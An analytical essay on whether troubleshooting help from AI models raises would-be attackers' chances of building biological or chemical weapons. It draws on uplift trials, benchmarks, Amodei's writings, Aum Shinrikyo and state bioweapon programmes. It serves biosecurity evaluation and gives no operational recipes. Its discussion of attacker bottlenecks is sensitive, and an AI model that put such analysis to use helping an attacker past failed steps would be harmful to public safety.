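# Troubleshooting help from AI models as a possible aid to attackers

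## What troubleshooting help is

Troubleshooting means finding out why an attempt failed and what to change before the next one. Mechanics, doctors, programmers and cooks all do it, and most people have asked a colleague, a neighbour or a web forum for help with it. People now also ask AI models, specifically large language models such as ChatGPT or Claude, which answer in ordinary language and can help with one problem over a long conversation. Many of these models are multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text, so a user can send a photograph of what went wrong.

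Nearly all of this help is harmless, and much of it is useful. It became a topic in AI safety because the same ability could help someone who is stuck while trying to make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. AI developers and government testers therefore try to measure how good the help is and how much difference it makes. Both require care in defining what counts as help.

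### Four kinds of help

An AI model can help a person whose bread will not rise in several ways. It can supply facts, such as that yeast is alive, feeds on sugars from the flour, and dies if it gets too hot. It can supply a plan, which for bread is a recipe with quantities, times and temperatures, and for a laboratory experiment is a protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions. It can troubleshoot the failed loaf. Or it can do the work itself, which for bread would require a robot but for software requires little more than permission to run commands on a computer.

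The baker might report that the dough barely rose in two hours. Dead yeast, a cold kitchen or too much salt would each explain that. Diagnosis, the part of troubleshooting that identifies the cause, usually requires one more observation whose result depends on which explanation is right. Here the baker can stir some of the same yeast into warm water with a pinch of sugar. If no foam appears after about ten minutes, the yeast is probably dead and the baker needs a fresh packet. If it foams, the kitchen or the salt is the more likely cause.

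Troubleshooting help mostly has to wait until something has failed, because it depends on what a particular person did and saw, including details they did not think worth mentioning. A library can hold facts and plans written in advance, such as a recipe, which can serve many bakers because its author doesn't need to know anything about them.

Troubleshooting help overlaps somewhat with instructions and planning help. A good recipe already contains some troubleshooting ("if the dough has not doubled, give it another hour"). Improving a plan with a model's help also looks a lot like troubleshooting, and Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave it its own category in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In their study for Amazon, some participants wrote a plan with a model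 from the start, while others wrote one without it and revised it with the model a day later. Specialists graded the plans on paper and nobody carried them out. The participants therefore had no failed attempt to learn from, so revising their plans was still planning help.

Testers also classify troubleshooting differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, scores scientific knowledge, protocol writing and troubleshooting separately in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a taxonomy a year earlier that puts the know-how for troubleshooting under hazardous knowledge. It mainly distinguishes models that know how to do a step from models that carry it out. A separate troubleshooting score is more informative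 about help with failed attempts, because a model could recite everything about yeast and still be poor at working out what happened in a particular kitchen. In a short companion piece, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI acknowledges that knowledge alone falls far short of the support a PhD researcher gives in the lab.

### Skill, and the step that decides the outcome

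Some of the help that researcher gives is tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing or by watching others. One example is knowing from the feel of the dough when to stop kneading. Some kinds of tacit knowledge are easier to convey in words or pictures than others.

Troubleshooting help matters most in a wet lab, where people handle physical samples rather than work on a computer. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that in biology, an untrained person's main barrier is often skill rather than knowledge. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, they watched ten employees with no wet-lab experience attempt a routine, harmless procedure. They distinguish help that improves a person's knowledge from help that makes them competent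 at the bench, and call only the second kind "real uplift".

A novice is a person with little or no hands-on training in the field concerned, but studies define the term differently. Gupta and colleagues wanted people with some grounding, so for biology they required at least one completed college course in a relevant life science. They excluded anyone with a degree in the field. The Los Alamos volunteers only had to lack wet-lab experience. A result for one group may not hold for the other, and neither group quite represents the general public.

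Most projects also have some steps that are much harder than others. A bottleneck step is one whose difficulty largely decides whether the whole project succeeds. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step. In a six-step project where a person has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of five steps and a 10% chance at the sixth, the chance of completing all six is about 6%. Perfecting one of the easy steps raises that to just under 7%, while raising the hard step from 10% to 50% raises it to about 30%. The value of a model's help therefore depends heavily on which steps it helps with, and excellent advice on the five easy steps may change the outcome very little.

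### Uplift, and how researchers measure it

Uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed with a model than with the other help available to them. Expressing it as a difference or as a ratio can leave quite different impressions. For example, going from a 1% chance to a 3% chance is a gain of two percentage points and also a tripling.

Uplift depends on the person and what other help they can get, as well as on the model. A baker who lives next door to a professional gains little from a model's advice on flat loaves, but someone with only a cookbook may gain a great deal from the same advice.

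People disagree about which alternatives should count. Gupta and colleagues compare a model with public tools such as an ordinary search engine. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* lists the baselines that companies had adopted by May 2025: Anthropic compared full access to its model with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever other research and tools the public could use. The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a beginner bakes a good loaf 20% of the time with the resources of 2021, 50% with last year's free model and 55% with the newest one. The newest model's uplift is 35 percentage points over the 2021 resources but only five over last year's model. The five points are the better guide to what releasing the newest model would change, while the 35 show how far the beginner's situation has moved since 2021, which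 a regularly updated baseline would hide. The Forum recognizes this advantage of a fixed year but doubts that it will hold up in the long term, and treats the question as open.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". A paper from the research organisation RAND uses it for any rise in human performance from access to AI, while AISI's earlier guidance uses it for help for bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. A claim of "uplift" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies for whom and compared with what.

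One of the two main tools researchers use to study these questions is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which they score models. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeat, and they usually include an expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach on the same questions. These baselines can be surprisingly low. On AISI's troubleshooting questions, specialists scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry, so a model can beat the experts and still answer many questions wrong.

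An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people working with a model against people working without one, ideally assigned to the groups at random. It costs far more than a benchmark and takes months, but it measures uplift directly. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's report on a trial it ran, compares the difference between benchmarks and trials to the difference between memorising a driver's manual and driving. Benchmarks may also understate how much a model helps, because a benchmark question typically gets one answer, whereas a person at work can come back with a second photograph or a better description. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) concludes from its own experiment that evaluators need tests of sustained interaction as well as the usual benchmarks. Uplift trials have also been run in cybersecurity.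 In the trial for RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which AISI commissioned, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

A trial can show little benefit from a model if most people in the group without one succeed anyway. A trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos had this problem. Three of the five participants who had only the internet completed the procedure within two attempts, although staff had helped people who got stuck. The researchers recommend that later studies pick tasks that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish. Such tasks make a trial more sensitive, but they also make the size of the measured uplift depend heavily on which task is chosen.

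### Why partial help could matter

An AI model that cannot make anything in a laboratory may still help a person who can, for example by helping them continue after a failure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that a model's help matters most when an attempt has failed.

Troubleshooting advice could matter even where it improves each attempt only modestly, because a plausible next thing to try may keep someone from giving up. In an invented example, a baker who has a 5% chance of success on each attempt and a 50% chance of quitting after each failure has about a 10% chance of ever succeeding. (With success chance *p* and quitting chance *q*, the formula is *p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).) Advice that doubles the chance of success per attempt to 10% raises the total to 18%. Advice that only cuts the chance of quitting to 10% raises it to 34%, and advice that does both raises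 it to 53%. The formula assumes that every attempt is alike, but real people learn from mistakes, repeat them, or run out of money and materials.

Researchers know very little about the rate at which real attackers quit. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose using this rate to decide how many people a trial should include. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of stopping after a failure, they suggest giving the model to at least 100 participants. Their own pilot had five, with two attempts each. Volunteers stop when the study ends, but an attacker with a grievance might keep trying for a year, so trials of this kind may miss any uplift that comes from persistence.

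Companies have included troubleshooting help in their definitions of dangerous AI models. A Frontier Model Forum brief describes a view shared by developers and biosecurity specialists that a model crosses a critical line when its specialised knowledge, troubleshooting guidance or instructions meaningfully reduce the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled person needs to create a biological threat. The brief also warns that information may not be enough, since such a person would still need a laboratory and materials.

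### Three kinds of attacker

How much the help matters also depends on who asks for it. An untrained individual has the most to learn, but may not notice that something has gone wrong, may describe it badly, or may be unable to carry out the remedy. A trained individual, such as somebody with a doctorate in a neighbouring field, can describe a failure precisely and act on advice, and may lack only a specialist who has seen the problem before. A well-funded group, such as a state programme, can hire that specialist, so a model should give it less uplift on familiar problems, though the group may attempt harder things for which no specialist has a ready answer.

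Untrained people far outnumber trained ones. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, roughly estimates how many people could make a virus in a laboratory, acting alone or in very small groups. Righetti counts about 150,000 people with wet-lab biology doctorates, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others, and guesses that 20%, 1% and 0.1% of them respectively could do it. If they had an "AI Lab Coach" that taught protocols and troubleshot experiments, he supposes the shares would rise to 40%, 11% and 1%. The coach would then add about 30,000 capable people with doctorates, but 2 million STEM graduates and 1.8 million others, most of whom would count as novices at a lab bench. The ten-point rise for the graduates is an assumption of the scenario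 and has not been observed, and Righetti expects only a minute fraction of any group ever to try. Much testing concentrates on novices because a modest uplift spread over millions of people could outweigh a large one among a few thousand.

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps that an actor must complete, and assumes that weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones. It finds that the likely perpetrator is still a highly capable one, because a weak actor rarely gets through every step. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. Help from an AI model would push in that direction if it effectively removed steps for novices. If it only made each step slightly easier, the paper's conclusion might still hold.

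The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers agreed unanimously only on the need to measure uplift for low-skilled people, although Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also had thresholds for more skilled people. Some specialists think this focus is too narrow. Al Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the 2020 model, complaining that the field fixates on a lone virus terrorist and neglects states and organised groups. Righetti limits his estimates to lone attackers and says misuse by states needs a separate analysis.

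## The argument that help with failed attempts matters most

Amodei begins the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of advanced AI, with his view that few people have both the ability and the desire to do great harm. Someone with the skill to cause a deadly outbreak is probably highly educated, with a promising career and a lot to lose, while most people who want to kill strangers lack the skill or the discipline. He worries that AI models could remove this protection by giving the skill to people with the motive.

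He is concerned that a model could go beyond supplying "fixed or static knowledge" and guide someone of average knowledge and ability through a long process that might otherwise go wrong, helping to debug it along the way. He compares this to technical support for a person who knows little about computers, although he expects the biological version to take weeks or months.

In technical support, a helper can get a caller who understands nothing about the machine to fix it by asking what is on the screen, suggesting something to try, and choosing the next question based on the result. But computers make this unusually easy, because they display error messages that the caller can read out exactly, and most fixes consist of clicking or typing. A loaf that has not risen comes with no error message, and many laboratory samples look the same whether or not the last step worked.

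Amodei also answers sceptics who said in 2023 that models only repeated what anyone could find on Google. He replies that this was never true, because a great deal of practical know-how can't be found there. Sceptics later said that models could explain theory but could not help anyone acquire a weapon. He replies that by mid-2025, according to Anthropic's measurements, models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

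Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 as tests of help with acquisition. In a post about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that novices with the model did somewhat better than novices without it, but that even the best-scoring plan contained mistakes that would have led to failure in practice. The scores do not measure whether a model would have helped the same people recover from their mistakes.

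Amodei thinks the best objection is that the people who would gain most from a model may never use it for an attack, because the process could take months even with the model's guidance and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience. This objection applies especially to troubleshooting, since a person can read a recipe in an afternoon but may need months to work through a series of failures. Amodei calls this lack of patience flimsy protection, because ideologically motivated terrorists have been willing to spend a lot of time and effort on an attack.

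### Earlier versions of the argument

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (June 2023), Sandbrink listed four ways language models might help someone misuse biology. They could teach, suggest routes to misuse, give instructions and troubleshooting help for experiments, and eventually do research with little human input. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its chief biologist failed at one laboratory step despite having relevant protocols, and Sandbrink suggested that he might have succeeded with tailored instructions and troubleshooting help. He added that an AI laboratory assistant could make a difficult feat look achievable, so that more people try it. He described all these risks as largely speculative and didn't rank the four kinds of help.

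The next month, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. He said models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably", and that without safeguards there was a substantial risk they could fill in all of them in two to three years. The testimony does not mention troubleshooting. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the next day, described the work behind it. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning the company's model, and the post concluded that the model's advantage over the internet alone was "likely small today" but growing fairly quickly. It also said that causing harm often requires stringing together many accurate pieces of information, so one alarming answer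 is weak evidence of danger.

Amodei made the connection to failed attempts a week after the hearing, in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said he was not particularly worried about the scary facts models could recite, because people could find those with a search engine. He described the missing pieces as "implicit knowledge" of what to do when a procedure goes wrong, such as recognising from the result that the temperature had been too low. He said "the thing that's keeping us safe" was that models mostly could not supply this yet, and sometimes made things up when they could. He put the chance of a real problem within two or three years at perhaps 50%.

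That period ended in the summer of 2026. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that models were likely approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process. So he thought the forecast was close to coming true, but did not claim that it already had.

Rocco Casagrande, whose company Gryphon Scientific tested models for AI developers, told a Senate forum that a colleague with postdoctoral experience of a particular virus had found the models' advice on common problems with it to be at "post-doc level" (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, 2023). According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on AI risks, the ability to diagnose failed experiments could significantly lower the barriers for attackers, especially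 at the stage where carrying out the work is the main obstacle.

### The five premises

None of these sources lays the argument out step by step. It needs five premises:

1. Hard projects fail mostly because attempts go wrong, and less often because nobody had a plan.
2. Good help with those failures is scarce for an attacker.
3. A helper who is not in the room can find the fault and explain the remedy through words and pictures.
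4. AI models do this well.
5. The people concerned can get this help out of a model and act on it.

The argument needs all five premises to hold. Someone who is 80% sure of each one, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33% sure of all five. In practice, each premise can be partly true, and can be true for some people or projects and false for others.

Critics of the argument often accept that plans are not the main obstacle. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, writes that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades. A person in an improvised laboratory would see experiments fail and might not learn why for weeks, if ever. Olvera concludes that AI's contribution is limited for now, because the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and years of practice. Amodei worries for almost the same reason. They disagree about whether the help a person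 needs after a failure is mostly information, which a model can give, or mostly skill, which it cannot.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that combining many stages of work, each of which needs different expertise, is a larger difficulty than fixing any single failed attempt. A model that helps fix individual experiments might do little about this, although in principle a person could also ask it how to combine the stages.

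Help with failures may be scarce because the people who can give it learned by failing themselves. OpenAI tests its models on troubleshooting questions that, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), only people who have tried the procedure would be able to answer. An attacker who asks such a person also has to explain what the work is for. But *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of a RAND paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, retells their account of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no real scientific training, worked from online sources and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. His case supports the view that dealing with failures is a large part of a difficult project. It also shows that a persistent person could do this before chatbots existed, so a model could have added less for him.

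How well words and pictures can convey advice depends on the kind of tacit knowledge involved. Sandbrink expected AI assistants to help little with muscle memory, but to help more with undocumented adjustments that a person can put into words and with problems that need knowledge from several fields. Brent and McKelvey go further and argue that people can break much so-called tacit knowledge into parts that a model can explain. Video may widen the range of problems models can help with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they can now give tailored advice through live video and audio. Advice can also fail because the user has trouble describing the problem. For this reason, one scientist interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) could not get useful help from ChatGPT with a faulty robot at remote field sites.

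The evidence that models troubleshoot well comes mainly from benchmarks, on which they now often match or beat specialists. But a model's answer to the same question can vary. When Casagrande's team asked each question at least ten times, the models got almost all of them right at least some of the time, but only some of them right nearly every time. The user therefore needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

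Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the argument fails for novices, because a person without the relevant background cannot judge a model's diagnosis and lacks the skill to act on even a correct one. Her point is strongest when checking a diagnosis is slow or expensive. A baker can check for dead yeast in ten minutes without knowing any biology. If the check took three weeks and used up the last of the materials, the baker would need to know in advance whether the advice was good.

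Early trials give her view some support. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models did far better on computer-based biology tasks than novices without them, but often worse than the models alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to models didn't raise the share of participants who completed the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial, even though participants could try each task as often as they liked.

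### Adding much and adding most

If all five premises are true, they give a reason to think that models help a lot when attempts fail. Showing that models help most at that point also requires comparing troubleshooting with the other kinds of help that the same model gives the same person. Someone who has no workable plan, or cannot get the materials, might benefit more from help with planning or sourcing, even if the model is an excellent troubleshooter.

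Amodei's essay supports the weaker claim. He says his concern goes beyond fixed knowledge, but he does not say that fixed knowledge matters less. He comes closer to the stronger claim in the 2023 interview, where he calls the know-how for handling failures the "key missing pieces" and dismisses what people could already look up. Even there, he compares models with a search engine and does not compare one kind of model help with another.

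There is little evidence for ranking some kinds of help above others. Casagrande said in 2023 that nobody had run a large enough experiment to show exactly how models help an attacker, or which kinds of information help most. He described a small exercise that RAND ran with his company, in which teams planned an imaginary attack on paper. Teams with a model wrote significantly better operational plans than teams with only the internet, but the scientific parts of their plans were not significantly different. This shows that planning help can be uneven, but it is not evidence about troubleshooting.

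Active Site's trial included real attempts, but participants with models could use them for everything, so the result combines every kind of help, and there are only hints about each one. People with models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the correct materials at similar rates. They also needed fewer attempts to succeed at growing cells, one of the tasks, which might reflect either better diagnosis of failures or better instructions at the start. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

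A trial could separate these effects by dividing people into four groups. One group could use a model only before their first attempt, one only after their first failure, one throughout, and one never. If most of the gain appeared in the group that got the model only after failing, that would be good evidence for the stronger claim, at least for that task and those people.

### A worked example

An invented example shows that either ranking is possible. A beginner wants to make a glazed teapot, which takes five independent steps, and can make up to three attempts at each step. The first attempt at each step has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the cause is a persistent fault, such as a kiln thermometer that reads too high, and every further attempt fails until somebody diagnoses it. After each failure, the chance of a correct diagnosis is *d*, and if the diagnosis is correct, the next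 attempt succeeds.

With three attempts, there are two chances to diagnose the fault before the last attempt. The chance that both diagnoses fail is (1 − *d*)², so the chance of getting through a step is

0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − (1 − *d*)²).

The chance of finishing the teapot is the chance of getting through each step, raised to the fifth power. A beginner with little help might have *d* = 0.1, which gives a 43% chance of getting through each step and a 1.5% chance of finishing. If a model raises *d* to 0.3, the chance of finishing rises to 12%, about eight times as high. If the model instead improves only the plan, so that the beginner is right first time in half of the steps and *d* stays at 0.1, the chance of finishing is 7.5%. With these numbers, help with failures raises the chance of finishing more than help with planning does.

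The comparison changes with the number of attempts that the beginner can afford.

| Attempts allowed at each step | Little help | Better diagnosis (*d* = 0.3) | Better planning (right first time in half of the steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 0.24% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.69% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 12% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 21% | 87% | 34% |

Diagnosis adds nothing when there is only one attempt, because there is no next attempt to improve. Planning still adds more when there are two attempts, but diagnosis adds more at three and far more at ten. The argument therefore fits cheap, quick attempts better than expensive ones. Time can limit attempts as much as money does. Active Site did not limit the number of tries, but its participants had to fit them into 39 four-hour sessions.

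As with any uplift, the gain is smaller if the beginner already has good help. A model that provides *d* = 0.4 gives a beginner a 23% chance of finishing. That is about 15 times the chance of a beginner with little help, but less than double the 12% chance of a beginner whose experienced friend already provides *d* = 0.3.

Sourcing is different because the beginner cannot make any attempts without clay and a kiln. If the beginner has only a one in ten chance of getting them, every figure above falls to a tenth of its value. Better diagnosis would then raise the chance of finishing from 0.15% to 1.2%, while help that guaranteed the materials would raise it to 1.5%. Sourcing help would be slightly more useful, even though it would not make the beginner any better at pottery.

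So far the example has assumed that every fault is an error of understanding that goes away once somebody explains it, such as not knowing that a kiln thermometer reads too high. But a beginner with an unsteady hand at the potter's wheel may keep making uneven walls even after hearing that they are uneven. Suppose that half of the faults are errors of manual skill like this one, and that the chance of fixing them after each failure stays at 0.1 even with the model's help. With *d* = 0.3 for the other half, the chance of finishing falls from 12% to 4.8%, which is lower than the chance with better planning. Practice tends to reduce errors of manual skill, but it also uses up attempts.

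Assuming that the steps are independent probably makes diagnosis look easier than it is. Olvera notes that difficulties at different steps of laboratory work interact. A mistake in the clay might show up only as a crack in the final firing, and the beginner would then have to work out which of the five steps caused it.

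## Why difficult projects fail, and who helps when they do

Sandbrink illustrated the value of troubleshooting help with Aum Shinrikyo, whose chief biologist had the relevant protocols and still got stuck. The cult's history is a good test of the first two premises, that hard projects fail mostly because attempts go wrong, and that attackers struggle to find good help with those failures. Aum had money, staff, several years and a leader who wanted mass killing, and it ran both a biological and a chemical programme, with very different results.

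### Aum Shinrikyo

Most of what outsiders know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his team interviewed senior members of the cult, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, discusses its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He says that apparently nobody had questioned the members in detail about the biological programme before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical one, which had killed people.

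By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and had spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology, but he lacked practical experience with bacteria, which the programme depended on. The cult attempted biological attacks in 1990 and 1993 but, as far as anyone knows, harmed no one in them.

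Bleek thinks the most likely reason is that the cult never obtained a dangerous organism. It had avoided the legitimate collections that supply laboratories, presumably because it feared the police would trace an order. So the failure probably began with a supply problem caused by secrecy. Other setbacks had nothing to do with laboratory work. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its facilities and did not revive the biological programme until 1992. Bleek also describes short attention spans and little patience with technical problems within the cult.

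The cult did leave failures undiagnosed. One of its products had no effect on mice, and a member who fell into a tank of it did not become ill, but the cult used it anyway. In most laboratories, a result like that would stop the work until someone explained it. A troubleshooter can only help people who notice that something is wrong and want to know why, and the leadership seems to have wanted attacks more than answers. Bleek does credit the cult with persistence and with trying to correct its errors after each failure. But the researchers who studied it still cannot say for certain what went wrong.

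Sandbrink may be right that better help would have got the chief biologist past the step where he failed, but it might still have made little difference. Bleek thinks the cult's failure had several causes, any one of which would have been enough. Even if it had solved the organism problem, it would probably have failed at a later stage. Suppose a group faces five obstacles and has a 10% chance of getting past each. Removing one obstacle raises its chance of finishing from 0.001% to 0.01%. A helper who stays for the whole project and raises the chance at every obstacle to 50% brings the total to about 3%. Amodei worries about this second kind of help, and success at a single step is poor evidence for or against that concern.

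The cult's chemical programme had the same leader, source of money and fear of the police as its biological programme, but it killed people on more than one occasion. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe". The comparison is imperfect because the two programmes had different staff, and the chemists' training may explain much of the difference. But bad management and fear of the police affected both programmes, so they cannot easily explain why only one of them worked. If Danzig is right, the biological programme also lacked practical skill, which would make it a mixed case for the argument, because diagnosis might have told the cult's biologists what was wrong without giving them that skill.

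Aum was also unusual. Bleek attributes its failure as much to its "often bungling approach" as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept. A commenter on Olvera's essay who has worked with DNA calls the cult freakishly incompetent and doubts that its example would be repeated.

### State programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares Aum with the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. She interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, and argues that these programmes were held back by how poorly they created, shared and used knowledge. How well they did this depended on management, secrecy, politics and money. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) collects four reviews of the book and her reply.

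One reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, had hoped for a table comparing the cases. She replied that a table might oversimplify the complex ways the factors interact. The table below may do so too, especially in its last column, because she does not sort the programmes by whether failures went undiagnosed.

| Programme | Advantages | Main troubles | Was undiagnosed failure the main trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|
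| United States | Nearly three decades of work; full research, production and testing capacity | Low priority, poor coordination, repeated reorganisation, nobody to defend the programme to politicians | Probably not. It made weapons, but they did not suit the military |
| Soviet Union | Enormous funds and staff; a long scientific tradition | Secrecy, political interference, sites far apart, faked results | In part. Factories got stuck with other people's instructions |
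| Iraq | A reasonably strong scientific base at the start | Party loyalists replaced scientists; violence, secrecy, interruptions | Hard to separate from the loss of expert staff |
| South Africa | Freedom from political interference | A director who used the programme for personal gain | Little sign of it |

The best evidence for the argument comes from the Soviet programme. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Russian institute designed a weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the factory could not make it. The factory took five years to achieve production, and the gaps in the staff's knowledge closed only when a team from the institute came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and expertise took three additional years of experiments.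 The staff had a plan, materials, money and government backing, but lacked help from people who knew the process.

Secrecy made this kind of trouble worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), argues that covert programmes suffer most because hiding the work restricts the spread of knowledge. Faked results do further damage, since experts need an honest account of what happened to diagnose a problem. If staff are afraid to report a failure, even an expert will look for the fault in the wrong place.

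Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, asks how the Soviet Union produced anything if its organisation was as bad as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says. He suggests that the programme's size and fragmentation, which she counts as weaknesses, may have sheltered its scientists from Moscow. She replies that some facility directors managed to work around the system but their achievements did not spread, and that by the 1960s the programme had achieved only about as much as the American one despite starting 20 years earlier. Both readings fit the facts, and the programmes are too few and differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most.

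They also disagree about what counts as failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a programme as successful only if it produces a working weapon that can cause mass casualties. Hymans points out that the South African programme did its assigned job, which was to supply death squads with assassination weapons. He also cites a 1979 accident at a Soviet facility that might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown in another direction. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that the accident involved an unfinished product and was not the use of a weapon. Hymans's point still matters for terrorism, because an army needs weapons it can store, aim and rely on, while a terrorist group may settle for much less. Lessons from state programmes may therefore exaggerate the obstacles such a group faces.

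Kathleen Vogel's book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* is mainly about how American analysts judge such programmes. Georgia Tech's 2013 announcement of the book lists its cases as Soviet anthrax weapons, supposed Iraqi mobile laboratories and two experiments in building genomes from synthetic parts. Vogel also published an article that year in a CIA journal, *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*. She complains there that official assessments count publications, materials and equipment but neglect troubleshooting, teamwork and local conditions.

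In one of the genome experiments, in 2002, an American university team built a virus from commercially available parts, and the publication alarmed politicians. Vogel found that the team had bought its materials fairly easily but had struggled with one preparation until they learned to judge, partly by eye, when it was ready. Others who lacked that judgement failed to repeat the work, even with the written protocol and free materials. Knowing which step had failed might have saved them time, but they would still have had to learn the judgement. The case is better evidence that attempts go wrong than that an explanation would fix them.

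### What written instructions leave out

Ordinary science has the same difficulty, and researchers can study it there without relying on prisoners or defectors. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded using written sources alone. The successful ones had all been in contact with someone who had built a working laser. Talking to a middleman who had never built one was not enough, and some laboratories failed even with a good informant.

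Collins's middlemen give some reason to doubt that AI models can help with troubleshooting, because models have not built anything either. But the middlemen were passing on what they had heard from a few colleagues, whereas a model is trained on a huge written record that includes many people's complaints about what went wrong. The laser study cannot show whether this training makes up for the lack of experience.

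Vogel cites other sociologists who reached similar conclusions. Michael Lynch found that even highly skilled scientists could not carry out some techniques competently without training in the laboratory that had introduced them. People who write instructions usually assume the reader can already troubleshoot. Publications are also much shorter than the work behind them. In the roundtable, Philip Egert recalls an influenza experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and filled eight pages of *Science*. Copying the experiment might take less time, though, because the original work was new.

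The most detailed numbers come from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which tried between 2013 and 2020 to repeat important experiments from 53 prominent papers. The project selected 193 experiments and completed 50, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021).

The papers did not describe any of the 193 experiments fully enough for the team to design a full protocol without asking the original authors. The team needed few clarifications for 17 experiments, some for 77, and moderate to extreme clarification for the other 99. A missing detail might be a catalogue number, the age of an animal or the number of cells to use. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For 32% they did not help at all or did not reply. One author answered a request for details by saying that "a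 standard procedure was used".

These figures, often cited as evidence of how much scientists depend on help, mostly reflect what this report calls help with planning, because the team asked its questions before it had started any experiments. The later figures are more relevant to troubleshooting. The project published peer-reviewed plans for 87 experiments and started 76 of them. By then it had a full protocol for each, which specialists had checked, and often the original authors' materials. Even so, 51 of the 76 experiments (67%) needed changes once work had begun. The laboratories made all the necessary changes for 21 of these, some of them for 18 and none for 12. The size of the necessary changes had almost no correlation with how fully the laboratories made them.

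Errington and colleagues describe one success and one failure in detail. In the success, a signal that the experiment relied on never appeared, although other checks showed that the earlier steps had worked. The team selected cells that gave a stronger signal and ran a small pilot study to find better timing, and the experiment then went ahead. In the failure, the cells would not take up a gene in sufficient numbers. The team tried changes suggested by the scientists who had first reported the experiment, along with new cells and new materials, but gave up when costs kept rising and no solution was in sight.

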